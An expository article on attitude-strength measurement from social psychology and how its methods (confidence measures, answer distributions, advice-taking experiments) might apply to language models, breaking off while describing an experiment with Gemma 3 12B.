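# Measuring how firmly language models hold values and facts with attitude strength methods from social psychology

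## What attitude strength means and how it is measured in people

In social psychology, an attitude is an overall evaluation of an object, person, issue or idea as good or bad. Attitude strength is how durable and consequential that attitude is, whether it is positive or negative. Psychologists came to treat strength as a separate quantity because a rating alone was a poor predictor of what people would later think or do.

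Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now raise the same problem. A model will state that it favours honesty over flattery, or that a certain vaccine is safe. Here, "stated values and facts" means what a model says it favours or takes to be true, without assuming that it has experiences or beliefs in the human sense. People who rely on such statements have reason to ask how easily the model can be made to state something else. No published study appears to have applied the full set of strength measures that psychologists use on people to a model, so most of the evidence about models comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

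Two people might both rate a carbon tax at 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). When a friend objects that the tax costs poor households a larger share of their income, one might immediately drop to 3, while the other grants that this is a drawback but stays at 6. Their original attitudes had the same direction and were equally far from the neutral point, so the ratings gave no sign that one of them would change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) ask which attitudes endure, and describe a similar pair of people who give the same answer one day, though only one gives it again later.

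### Four defining features

The usual definition comes from the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who in 1995 equated strength with durability and impact. In *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, Miller and Peterson (2004) specify that a strong attitude is stable over time, resists attempts to change it, influences how its holder processes information, and guides behaviour.

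Stability and resistance are easy to confuse. A person may hold the same opinion on another country's fishing quotas for ten years simply because nobody ever argues with them about it. The opinion is stable, but its resistance is unknown until somebody argues against it.

Research on attitude strength began with one of its features, influence on behaviour. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker concluded that attitudes predict actions poorly, and his colleagues responded by asking which attitudes predict actions and when. Stability is part of the answer, since an attitude can hardly guide an action if the person no longer holds it by then. However, the features of strength do not always occur together. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) describes cases in which people whose weak attitude is threatened act to restore their certainty, and so behave more extremely than people with a stronger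 attitude.

### Attributes that predict strength

Waiting two years to see whether an attitude lasts is slow, and so psychologists look for properties they can measure today that forecast durability and impact. Five of these strength attributes matter most here:

- importance, or how much the holder cares about the attitude;
- certainty, or how sure the holder is that the attitude is correct or is really their own;
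- extremity, or how far the attitude lies from the neutral point of its scale;
- accessibility, or how quickly or easily the attitude comes to mind;
- ambivalence, or the degree to which favourable and unfavourable evaluations of the same object coexist.

High ambivalence should go with weak attitudes, and high values of the other four attributes with strong ones. Reviews differ on which attributes to include. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) cites one review that lists eleven and another that lists seven. The longer list adds attributes such as how much the holder knows about the object and whether the attitude rests on moral conviction. The shorter one leaves out extremity. Psychologists also dispute whether the attributes reflect one underlying property or several.

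The shorter list comes from *Attitude strength* (Luttrell and Sawicki, 2020), whose subtitle distinguishes "predictors" from "defining features". This distinction guards against a circular test. Suppose a researcher scores strength by averaging how certain people say they are and how well they withstood a counterargument, and then reports that certain people have strong attitudes. The scoring method partly guarantees this result. Even if certainty and resistance were uncorrelated and had equal variance, certainty would correlate at about .71 with their average, because it makes up half of it. To learn whether certainty predicts resistance, the researcher has to leave certainty out of the resistance score.

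Conner and his co-authors measured the attributes of attitudes separately from the outcomes, which allowed them to rank the attributes as predictors. They surveyed 477 British adults three times at monthly intervals, starting in December 2020, about six ways of guarding against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering. They measured eight attributes in the first survey and used the later ones to see how stable the attitudes were and how well they predicted behaviour. Tested singly, every attribute except elaboration (how much thought a person had given the matter) predicted stability. Six attributes moderated the link between attitude and behaviour when tested singly, two did when all eight were tested together, and only importance still did once the researchers controlled for stability. That puts importance first among the predictors, at least for precautions against one disease in one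 winter, when most people encountered the subject constantly.

### Questions, distances and seconds

Researchers usually measure importance and certainty by asking people directly. One of the importance items in the COVID-19 surveys was "How deeply do you care about wearing a face covering in public places?", with answers from 1 (not at all deeply) to 7 (extremely deeply). *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how search results and AI-generated podcasts shift opinions, uses the question "How important is your attitude on this topic to you?", also with a seven-point scale. Small changes in wording matter more than one would expect. Miller and Peterson report experiments in which ratings of an issue's importance to the respondent personally were associated with voting on the issue, writing to politicians and giving money to lobbies, but ratings of its importance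 to the country as a whole were associated with none of these.

Certainty questions look much the same. Conner and his co-authors asked people how certain they were of what they thought about each precaution, and separately how certain they were of what they felt. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, lets people answer "very certain", "pretty certain" or "not very certain". Certainty may involve two things, and *Values and attitude certainty* argues for separating them. Clarity is a sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness is a sense that the attitude is right. A juror can be clear that she thinks the defendant is guilty but unsure that she is right. Only correctness has an obvious meaning for factual claims. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues classify their certainty question as a measure of "belief strength", separate from their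 measures of attitude strength.

Researchers can calculate extremity from the attitude rating itself, without asking another question. On a scale from 1 to 7, they subtract the midpoint, 4, from the rating and drop the sign, so a 6 and a 2 both score 2. This is convenient, but the score then depends on the same rating whose strength is in doubt. A two-point drop that turns a supporter at 5 into an opponent at 3 would leave someone who started at 7 still a supporter.

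Researchers measure accessibility by timing responses. In a telephone survey, the interviewer's software times the gap between the end of the question and the start of the answer. Some researchers start timing at the beginning of the question instead. Miller and Peterson know of only one comparison of the two methods, and it found no systematic difference. In the laboratory, experimenters sometimes briefly show people strings of letters and ask whether each is a word. People whose attitude to race is accessible, for example, should recognise words connected with race faster.

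### The arithmetic of mixed feelings

An ordinary rating scale doesn't capture ambivalence. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, whose view of suicide would come out as neutral or slightly positive on a scale from bad to good, even though he is conflicted about it. Someone who had never thought about suicide might give the same rating.

The remedy is to ask twice. Respondents first consider only what is good about the object and rate how positive they are, then consider only what is bad and rate how negative they are. With P for the positive rating and N for the negative one, a common index is

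ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term grows with the intensity of the two reactions, and the second subtracts the gap between them. According to *Ambivalence versus Valence*, most formulas in this literature combine intensity and similarity in some such way. Someone with P = 4 and N = 3 scores 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, while someone with P = 4 and N = 0 scores 2 − 4 = −2. A high score requires intensity as well as balance, since P = 1 and N = 1 gives only 1, while P = 4 and N = 4 gives 4. The minus sign in −2 has no special meaning, because if the ratings ran from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, every score would rise by 1 and the order of people would stay the same.

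The index overlaps with people's own reports of feeling conflicted, but the two are not interchangeable. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, gave 100 German students a description of an imaginary fellow student in four adjectives, with anywhere from none to all four negative. The index (he writes it as three times the weaker rating minus the stronger, which is double the formula above) peaked, as it should, when two adjectives were good and two bad. It also correlated at .62 with the students' own reports of mixed feelings and contradictory beliefs. In earlier studies, the correlations between such formulas and direct reports ranged from .21 to .52.

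### Reports about an attitude and signs of it at work

Riketta's two measures are of different kinds. The psychologist John Bassili called a measure "meta-attitudinal" if it relies on people's own assessment of their attitude, and "operative" if it is derived from the process that produces the answer. The question "How mixed are your thoughts and feelings about issue X?" is meta-attitudinal. The formula is operative because it is applied to separate lists of likes and dislikes, without people having to report whether they feel torn. Response speed can also be measured either way, by asking respondents whether an opinion came to mind quickly or by timing them.

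Miller and Peterson describe a comparison by Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick of self-report and operative measures of knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility. The two measures of the same attribute were virtually uncorrelated, with ambivalence a partial exception. They also predicted different outcomes, such as political activism and the choice of what to read. Bassili had found that operative measures predicted resistance and stability better, and wanted researchers to prefer them. Miller and Peterson think that goes too far, because people's impressions of their own attitudes can have consequences even when the impressions are wrong. The 2023 review similarly treats both kinds of measure as useful. The finding is a problem for testing language models, because the easiest method by far is to ask the model how certain it is, and even in people such reports can fail to match how the attitude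 operates.

### When measures should agree and when they should not

Psychologists have a standard way of judging whether a set of measures works, set out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). It starts from the observation that every score reflects both the trait a researcher wants to measure and the method used to measure it. For example, a person who favors the top end of rating scales will look both very certain and very committed. The variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance, and researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods to detect it.

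The invented matrix below covers two attributes, extremity and accessibility, each measured by two methods. The first is self-report, in which people say how extreme their view is and how fast it came to mind. The second measures extremity by how far their answer is from the midpoint of the scale, and accessibility by how fast they respond. Each entry is a correlation across people.

| | Extremity, self-report | Accessibility, self-report | Extremity, from the answer | Accessibility, from the answer |
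|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity, self-report | (.85) | | | |
| Accessibility, self-report | .40 | (.80) | | |
| Extremity, from the answer | .60 | .15 | (.90) | |
| Accessibility, from the answer | .20 | .55 | .35 | (.75) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with a repetition of itself, and they should be high. The values .60 and .55 should also be high because each is for two methods of measuring the same attribute, and agreement between such methods is called convergent validity.

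The remaining cells should be low, or at least lower. The .15 and .20 correlations are between different attributes measured by different methods. If they were as large as .60, a researcher would have no grounds for calling extremity and accessibility different things. The .40 and .35 correlations are between different attributes measured by the same method. They should also be below .60 and .55, and they are. Measures of different constructs have discriminant validity when they do not merely duplicate one another. Campbell and Fiske also want the attributes to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three attributes to check properly.

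The matrix also shows method variance. Extremity and accessibility correlate at .35 to .40 when measured by the same method, but at only .15 to .20 when measured by different methods. Both comparisons involve the same attributes, so the difference of about .20 comes from the method. For example, impatient respondents may immediately click the end of the scale, which gives them high scores for both extremity and accessibility.

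Real matrices are often far worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, measured by classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that the four traits reflect a general factor of good character.

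Asking the same question twice in slightly different words does not solve the problem. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and reserve validity for agreement between methods that differ as much as possible. Later statisticians replaced inspecting the cells of the correlation matrix with fitting formal models. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists estimation failures and a lack of consensus on how to specify these models, and proposes returning to the original logic with better estimates of the correlations. In these terms, Holbrook and Krosnick found correlations close to zero where they should be high. Either one of the measures is poor or the two measure different things, and Holbrook and Krosnick conclude the latter.

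### Answers without an attitude behind them

All of this assumes that people have an attitude to measure, which the political scientist Philip Converse doubted. American researchers had interviewed the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and answers to the same policy questions two years apart correlated at only about .3 to .5 (Smith, 1981, *Nonattitudes*). Genuine changes of mind did not fit the data, because the overall split of opinion barely moved and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, although more time should have allowed more change.

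Converse proposed that many respondents had no position and picked an answer more or less at random, out of courtesy or to hide their ignorance. Such answers are called non-attitudes. He tested the idea with a deliberately crude model that contains only two kinds of people, those who never change their answer and those who guess. If 40 per cent of respondents guess between yes and no with even odds, half of them, 20 per cent of the sample, will switch sides between the first interview and the second. The other 20 per cent will repeat their answer by chance and look the same as the 60 per cent with real opinions. In the third interview, the switchers should show no correlation between their second and third answers, because they are all guessers. The consistent group is one quarter guessers, so it should show a correlation of about .75. Predictions of this kind matched Converse's data almost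 perfectly on a question about the government's role in power and housing, and came fairly close on other questions.

Critics looked at the same interviews and blamed the questions. Christopher Achen argued that people held steady attitudes but that vague questions led to poor measurements of them, and Robert Erikson rejected a literal reading of the two-group model. Smith thinks there is no sharp line between attitudes and non-attitudes. Some respondents do not know what the question refers to, while others understand it and form a sincere opinion on the spot. There is separate evidence that at least some respondents guess. When interviewers explicitly offer "don't know", the share who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In an Illinois survey, between 62 and 83 per cent of the people who lacked a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion on it.

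Non-attitudes may enter language models through their training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the outputs they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgements are non-attitudes or preferences that annotators construct on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They take answers as evidence of genuine preferences when the answers hold over time and across equivalent wordings, predict actual choices and fit with related attitudes.

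Consistency is not enough, however. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is consistent, but rates a different quality than a colleague who takes it to mean "kind". Comparing two populations also requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the instrument relates to its construct in the same way in both. Researchers cannot assume that this holds between people and language models.

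### Getting an answer out of a language model

The simplest procedure is to give the model a questionnaire item, as one would give a person. An experimenter shows it a statement, asks for a single number from 1 to 7 and records the answer. That number is one sample from the answers the model could have given. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the software then picks a token according to those probabilities. A model that gives 5 a probability of .55 and 2 a probability of .45 will look like a mild supporter slightly more than half the time and like an opponent the rest of the time.

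A model's answer distribution is the full set of probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers. Experimenters can measure it in two ways. One is repeated sampling, in which the experimenter sends the same prompt many times, always in a fresh conversation, and counts the answers. More draws make the estimate more precise. If the true probability of an answer is .70, the standard error of the estimate is about .10 with 20 draws and about .05 with 100.

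If the developer exposes token probabilities, the experimenter can read them directly instead of counting repeated answers. Suppose the model assigns .40 to "5", .30 to "6" and .10 to "7", and spreads the remaining .20 over tokens that are not ratings, such as the opening word of a refusal. Dividing by .80 turns the three ratings into .50, .375 and .125, with a mean of about 5.6, but it hides the 20% chance that the model would not have given a rating. With models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the probabilities at the final number can mislead, because the reasoning has often nearly determined the answer by then. The ratings vary from one chain of reasoning to the next, so the experimenter has to sample repeatedly to measure their spread.

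A model can give the same answer in every sample without that answer being stable over time. Converse's voters had two years between interviews in which to change their minds, whereas a model's hundred answers all start from the same prompt and the same trained network. Agreement between samples also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a model split .51 to .49 between two answers will give the first practically every time. A narrow distribution doesn't show resistance either, since a model may put 99 per cent of its probability on 6 and then, after one objection, put 99 per cent on 2.

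A narrow distribution of answers may not reflect the model's attitude to the statement. Experimenters can check by reversing the scale, so that 7 means strong opposition. A model that supported the statement with a 6 should then answer 2. If it puts 90 per cent of the probability on 6 both times, it is biased toward that digit.

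## Whether attitude strength in people is one property or several

If importance, certainty, extremity and the other attributes all reflect a single underlying strength, researchers can measure whichever is easiest and use it as a proxy for the rest. One good question about certainty would then be enough to measure how strongly a voter holds an attitude, and perhaps how strongly a language model does. But if the attributes are separate properties, a high score on one is weak evidence about the others, and averaging them may hide important differences.

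Psychologists have argued for decades about whether attitude strength is one property or several. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, divide them into "lumpers" and "splitters". Lumpers point out that the attributes of attitude strength have similar effects. People who find an attitude important tend to keep it and act on it, and so do people who are certain of it or know a lot about the subject. Verplanken, and later Priester and his colleagues, explained this overlap with one underlying variable. Bassili used two, as did Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas.

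Splitters, including Jon Krosnick and Penny Visser, reply that similar effects can have different causes. An accountant may know everything about inheritance tax and not care whether it exists. A daughter may care more about her father's cancer treatment than anything else but have no idea whether surgery is the right choice. Splitters expect attributes such as knowledge, importance and certainty to arise in different ways and to have at least some different consequences.

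For a long time, few researchers checked whether attitude strength was one property or several. According to Miller and Peterson, social psychologists treated its attributes as interchangeable, while political scientists studied one attribute at a time and ignored the others. Political scientists even use "salience" sometimes for importance and sometimes for accessibility.

### How factor analysis groups measures

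Most of the lumpers' evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measures in terms of a few underlying variables, called factors. Six measures, for example, form fifteen pairs, each with its own correlation, and the researcher looks for one, two or three factors that would roughly reproduce them.

A measure's loading on a factor shows how closely the two are related. If importance loads at .8 on a factor and knowledge at .7, and they share only that factor, importance and knowledge should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56. If they share two uncorrelated factors, the expected correlation is the sum of the products for each factor.

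In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher doesn't specify in advance which measures belong together. Visser ran one in 1998 on people's attitudes to capital punishment and to legalised abortion, and Eaton and her co-authors reprint the loadings:

| | Capital punishment, factor I | Capital punishment, factor II | Abortion, factor I | Abortion, factor II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | .88 | .14 | .93 | .05 |
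| Knowledge | .86 | .19 | .77 | .29 |
| Importance | .78 | .36 | .70 | .42 |
| Affective-cognitive consistency | .29 | .76 | .08 | .84 |
| Extremity | .05 | .83 | .23 | .75 |
| Certainty | .46 | .75 | .36 | .79 |

Affective-cognitive consistency is the degree to which a person's feelings and beliefs about the object agree. On both issues, importance, knowledge and elaboration load on the first factor, and the other three load on the second. Someone who prefers fewer categories could reasonably conclude that there are two kinds of strength, one related to involvement in the issue and the other to having a definite view.

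Measures that load mainly on different factors can still be closely related. Certainty loads mainly on the second factor but also substantially on the first. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the loadings for capital punishment imply a correlation of about .63 between importance and certainty (.78 × .46 + .36 × .75). The same calculation gives only .34 for importance and extremity.

A 2006 review by Visser, Bizer and Krosnick found that other researchers' analyses had produced similar groupings. If attitude strength were a single property, one factor should have accounted for all six attributes. More recently, Luttrell and Togans also concluded that the attributes do not consistently load on one factor.

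Certainty is the hardest attribute to place because it has sizeable loadings on both factors. A different issue, sample or set of measures could move it from one group to the other, even if the correlations changed only a little.

### Correlations produced by the rating scale

Splitters also object that some of the correlations may be false to begin with. Suppose importance and certainty are unrelated, and that each has a variance of 1 across people. Everyone rates both on a scale from 1 to 7, and some people prefer high numbers whatever the question. That habit adds the same quantity to a person's two ratings. If it has a variance of 0.5 across people and is unrelated to either attribute, then

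- each rating has a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5;
- the covariance of the two ratings is 0.5, all of it from the habit;
- their correlation is 0.5 / 1.5 = .33.

Six unrelated attributes measured in this way would all correlate with one another at .33. A single component would account for 44 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and a researcher might well name it "attitude strength" when it reflected only a tendency to choose high numbers. A general factor in a language model's questionnaire answers could also reflect only this tendency.

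The artefact also casts some doubt on the published groupings. Researchers usually measure importance and elaboration with rating scales, so the two may load on the same factor partly because they share a method. Researchers measure accessibility by timing responses, so it may look more separate from the other two than it is.

The remedy is to measure each attribute by at least two methods, following the logic of Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Suppose a second method has its own response habit, also with a variance of 0.5 but unrelated to the first. If importance and certainty are unrelated, importance measured by one method and certainty measured by the other will correlate at zero. The two measures of importance will correlate at 1/1.5, or .67. If the true correlation between the attributes were .40, the correlation across methods would be .40/1.5, or .27, and dividing this by .67 would recover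 the .40. A researcher who used the same rating scale for both attributes would have observed a correlation of (.40 + .50)/1.5, or .60.

Confirmatory factor analysis makes this kind of correction for all the measures at once. The researcher writes each score as the sum of an attribute, a method and random error, and specifies beforehand which measures reflect which attribute. Software then finds the values that best reproduce the observed correlations and reports the size of the remaining discrepancies. Removing the method's contribution usually lowers the estimated correlation between two attributes, and removing random error raises it.

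Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, present confirmatory factor analysis as a general way to judge both a whole matrix and each measure in it, but they note that the model works poorly when methods and traits interact. For instance, a shared scale might inflate the correlation between two closely related attributes more than the correlation between two unrelated ones. The arithmetic above would then be wrong, because it adds the same amount to every pair. Models that multiply the effects of trait and method are one possible solution.

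In *Attitude Strength: One Construct or Many Related Constructs*, Krosnick and colleagues (1993) applied this method in three studies. The studies measured extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge, intensity, interest, direct experience, accessibility and affective-cognitive consistency. They also included two measures from an older tradition, the latitude of rejection (the range of positions on an issue that a person finds unacceptable) and the latitude of noncommitment (the range a person neither accepts nor rejects). Some of the attributes were strongly related, but most were not, and the correlations required a model with several factors. The researchers concluded that it made most sense to treat all of the attributes as distinct.

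That conclusion goes a little further than the result. "Some are strongly related" is compatible with the attributes forming a few clusters, and the statistical test favors treating attributes as separate more than it appears to. A model that merges two attributes fixes their correlation at exactly 1. With a large enough sample, the test will reject that model even if the attributes correlate at .95, although measuring one of them would be enough for most purposes.

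### Opposite answers from the same correlations

Visser's exploratory analysis put importance and knowledge on one factor, but her confirmatory analysis of the same correlations favored treating them as separate constructs. The usual index of misfit, the root mean square error of approximation, should be .06 or lower. It was .37 for capital punishment and .39 for abortion when the model merged the two constructs, and .03 and .06 when the model kept them separate.

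An invented example shows how both analyses can be right. Suppose two questions about importance correlate at .80, two questions about knowledge also correlate at .80, and each importance question correlates at .50 with each knowledge question. If everything else in the survey correlates with these four at only .10, an exploratory analysis that extracts a few broad factors will group the four together. But a single factor fits the four best when it predicts a correlation of .60 for every pair, which is too low for two of the pairs and too high for the other four. Two factors that correlate at about .63 fit perfectly. Importance and knowledge are then separate properties that are more closely related to each other than to anything else in the survey.

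Eaton and colleagues cite confirmatory analyses from three other sources that agree with the 1993 result. Separate constructs always fitted better than common factors. Even so, Eaton and colleagues think more factor analysis will not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which kind of factor analysis the researcher chooses. They propose asking whether two attributes have the same causes and effects. If so, the attributes may still be worth merging even if they correlate only weakly; if not, they should stay separate even if they correlate strongly.

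### Different causes and different effects

Visser, Krosnick and Simmons (2003) applied this test to importance and certainty, using people's attitudes to policies around an election. People who were certain of their attitude were less likely to find any candidate other than their favourite acceptable, while importance made no difference. Both attributes predicted an intention to vote, but only importance predicted who actually voted. The coefficients for turnout were 2.02 for importance and −0.34 for certainty, and the certainty coefficient was not reliably different from zero.

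People who were certain of their view and also thought the issue important were especially likely to write to an official or attend a public meeting. The study is correlational, so a third characteristic, such as general interest in politics, might explain part of the link between importance and turnout. Still, two interchangeable measures of one property would probably not differ so much on the same outcome.

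In 2007 Visser, Krosnick and Norris compared importance with knowledge, the pair that had shared a factor. People attached more importance to a policy if it affected their material interests, if it mattered to people close to them, or if they connected it with their core values. Their knowledge depended on how much news they encountered and how closely they followed it. When a law they opposed was passed, people were more upset if the issue was important to them (a coefficient of .56), but how much they knew about it had practically no effect (.01). People who considered an issue more important also tended to want more information about it, while those who knew more about it did not.

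When people read conflicting evidence, those who thought the issue important moved less towards a moderate position (−.17), and those who knew more about it moved further (.12). The effect of knowledge was small and only marginally significant, so it only weakly supports the idea that knowledge makes people more open to evidence. The difference between the two effects is more informative, because they would largely cancel out if importance and knowledge were averaged into one score.

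Certainty and accessibility are the most clearly separated attributes of attitude strength. Bassili suggested that people judge how certain they are by how easily an attitude comes to mind, and the two attributes have sometimes loaded on the same factor. But Berger (1992) found that having people express an attitude repeatedly made it more accessible without making them more certain of it, while repeatedly giving them relevant information made them more certain without making the attitude more accessible. A correlation between the two attributes could not have shown that each can change without the other. Certainty also affected how closely people's behaviour matched their attitude, and accessibility did not.

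Some evidence less clearly supports the view that attitude strength is several properties. *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) reports six studies of how strength changes with age. In one, interviewers asked 1,511 American adults whether the United States should intervene in an invented war, and then whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite. Forty-six per cent said they would. Across the studies, people were most open to change in early and late adulthood, while importance, certainty and how much people thought they knew were all highest in middle age.

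Three attributes followed the same curve with age, and openness to change followed its mirror image, which is roughly what we would expect if attitude strength were one property. However, the attributes and openness to change differed in how they related to education, gender and race, and Visser and Krosnick took this as evidence that attitude strength is not a single property. Both patterns could occur if something the attributes share changes with age while each attribute also has its own influences.

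### Strength as an umbrella term

Eaton and her co-authors argue that attitude strength is an umbrella term for several kinds of outcome that different causes produce through different processes, rather than a psychological construct, even a multidimensional one. An attitude based on a large store of facts and an attitude tied to someone's core values are both "strong", but we can't infer from that what would weaken either. According to their review, no study has found two strength-related attributes with the same causes or completely overlapping effects.

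That standard is severe, because two measures can have different causes and still have something in common. Scores on a vocabulary test depend on reading, and scores on an arithmetic test depend on practice with numbers, yet the scores correlate, and many psychologists explain this by a general ability that contributes to both. Different causes show only that the measures are not interchangeable. Another limitation is that Visser or Krosnick took part in most of the tests, although Berger's results are independent.

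Some of the research that Eaton and her co-authors describe even points to shared causes. In experiments by Visser and Mirabile, students discussed campus issues, such as unannounced dormitory searches, with a group whose opinions the researchers had made to seem either uniform or diverse. Students in diverse groups were more likely to change their attitude when they later met an opposing argument. Surveys of people's real social circles found that those surrounded by people who agreed with them had attitudes that were more resistant, more stable and more closely matched by their behaviour. Since a single circumstance goes with three of the defining features of strength, those features may be more unified than a list of separate properties. Eaton and her co-authors could answer that like-minded friends act through three separate processes, by raising certainty, reducing ambivalence and making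 it socially harder to disagree.

### When averaging makes sense

Many researchers combine the attributes into one index of strength, which is reasonable because each attribute is a noisy measure and averaging cancels some of the noise. Suppose that five attributes each correlate at .30 with how well people later resist a counterargument, and at .40 with one another. The average of the five will correlate with resistance at .42. A researcher who only wants to predict which attitudes will survive, and not to explain why, therefore has good reason to use the index.

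An index also does not have to assume a common cause. Sociologists combine income, education and occupation into a measure of social position without assuming that one hidden quantity produces all three. Eaton and colleagues hold that averaging attributes makes sense only if they reflect common factors. That is true of an index meant to measure an underlying property, but not of one meant only to predict. The COVID-19 surveys by Conner and colleagues also give some practical support for combining the attributes, since most of those that helped to predict behaviour on their own no longer did so alongside the others.

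An index works only when all its attributes correlate with an outcome in the same direction. If one attribute correlates with the outcome at .30 and another at −.30, their average correlates with it at zero. In the election study, importance and certainty did not conflict this sharply, but averaging them would have predicted turnout less well than importance alone. In research on how question wording changes people's answers, different attributes mattered for different effects, and a combined index did not reliably predict them.

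Certainty may not always make an attitude firmer. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) tests the hypothesis that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. If so, becoming more certain of a one-sided view should help a person resist an opposing argument, but becoming more certain of having mixed feelings might not. An index that adds certainty and subtracts ambivalence cannot represent this, because each unit of certainty raises the score by the same amount at every level of ambivalence.

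Researchers can therefore justify using an index to predict a broad outcome if they have shown that its parts predict that outcome in the same direction. But an index is a poor way to find out whether strength is one property, because combining the parts into a single score assumes that it is.

### The human pattern as a set of predictions

The evidence supports treating the attributes of attitude strength as related but not interchangeable. Importance is closest to knowledge and elaboration, less close to certainty, and furthest from extremity. Visser correlated measures across people answering about the same issue, so correlating one model's importance and certainty ratings across a hundred issues would not test for the same pattern. A person might be more certain about the issues they care about most, even if the people who care most about any one issue are no more certain about it than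 other people. The closest equivalent of the human design is to correlate ratings across many models, one issue at a time.

Tests that change one attribute and measure another are easier to apply to language models because they do not depend on who or what else is in the sample. The table gives both kinds of prediction.

| Pair | Expected grouping, if models resemble people | What should separate the pair |
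|---|---|---|
| Importance and elaboration | Same factor | No established test |
| Importance and knowledge | Same broad factor, but a merged model fits badly | A link to core values raises importance; exposure to news raises knowledge |
| Importance and extremity | Different factors | No established test |
| Importance and certainty | Different factors, but closely correlated | Importance predicts action; certainty predicts rejection of the alternatives |
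| Certainty and accessibility | Sometimes the same factor | Repeating the attitude raises accessibility only; relevant information raises certainty only |

The groupings count as evidence only if researchers measure each attribute by more than one method, since six ratings on one scale can correlate at .33 even when they share no underlying property. The last two rows are the most demanding because a model could reproduce every human correlation and still fail them, for example if merely repeating a statement made the model report more certainty.

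## Certainty and changing an answer after advice

People who are certain of an attitude are usually hard to talk out of it. To test whether this holds for language models, researchers first have to choose how to measure a model's certainty. The three main options are to ask the model for a confidence score, read the probability it gives its answer, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. An answer can look certain on one measure and doubtful on another.

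### Three measures of a model's certainty

Stated confidence is the easiest measure of certainty to obtain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists it as needing only the model's text output and a single run, so it works even where the developer hides token probabilities. But the score is generated text, and it may barely vary. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On a set of difficult exam questions, more than 98 per cent of the ratings from Google's Gemma 4 31B were 100, although each of the four models tested on them got fewer than half right.

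A confidence score that does vary may track something other than correctness. In Kumaran's experiment, models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Their ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities didn't reliably predict one better than the other. The experiment didn't test resistance, because nobody argued with the models, though a measure of how ready a model is to stand by its answer seems well suited to studying attitude strength.

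Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. Raw probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers use questions with known answers to rescale them until, for example, answers given 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. This works best when the permitted answers are single tokens such as "a" and "b". In free text, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and so seem unsure on a question it would always get right. On a yes/no question, the probability also measures how far the answer is from an even split, so it can't separate certainty from extremity.

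Agreement across samples avoids the problem of wording if the researcher counts answers with the same meaning together. But it takes many samples and measures high probabilities only coarsely. If the true probability of an answer is .97, 100 samples still have about a 5 per cent chance of all agreeing. With open-ended questions, even the most common answer may be unstable. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1-mini answered the same question 50 times. The most common answer differed between the two runs in 40 per cent of the pairs for graduate-level science questions and 82 per cent for competition mathematics.

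Different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions during one conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked several confidence signals through the same short dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence fell as the user kept sending messages, even when the user only repeated the question and accuracy stayed flat. The likelihood of the answer's tokens often rose in the same turns, which Tran attributes to the model repeating itself more fluently. Researchers also haven't settled which measure is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for identical answers.

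### Advice from a model that did not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested how token probability relates to changing an answer. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model picked an option, and the researchers recorded its rescaled probability as the model's initial confidence.
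2. A second prompt repeated the question. It either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
3. The same prompt described the advice of another language model and gave that model's accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of an answer.
4. The model gave its final answer.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. They combined two displays (first answer shown or hidden), three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy into 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. Hiding the first answer has no equivalent in research on people, because people can't be made to forget an answer they have just given.

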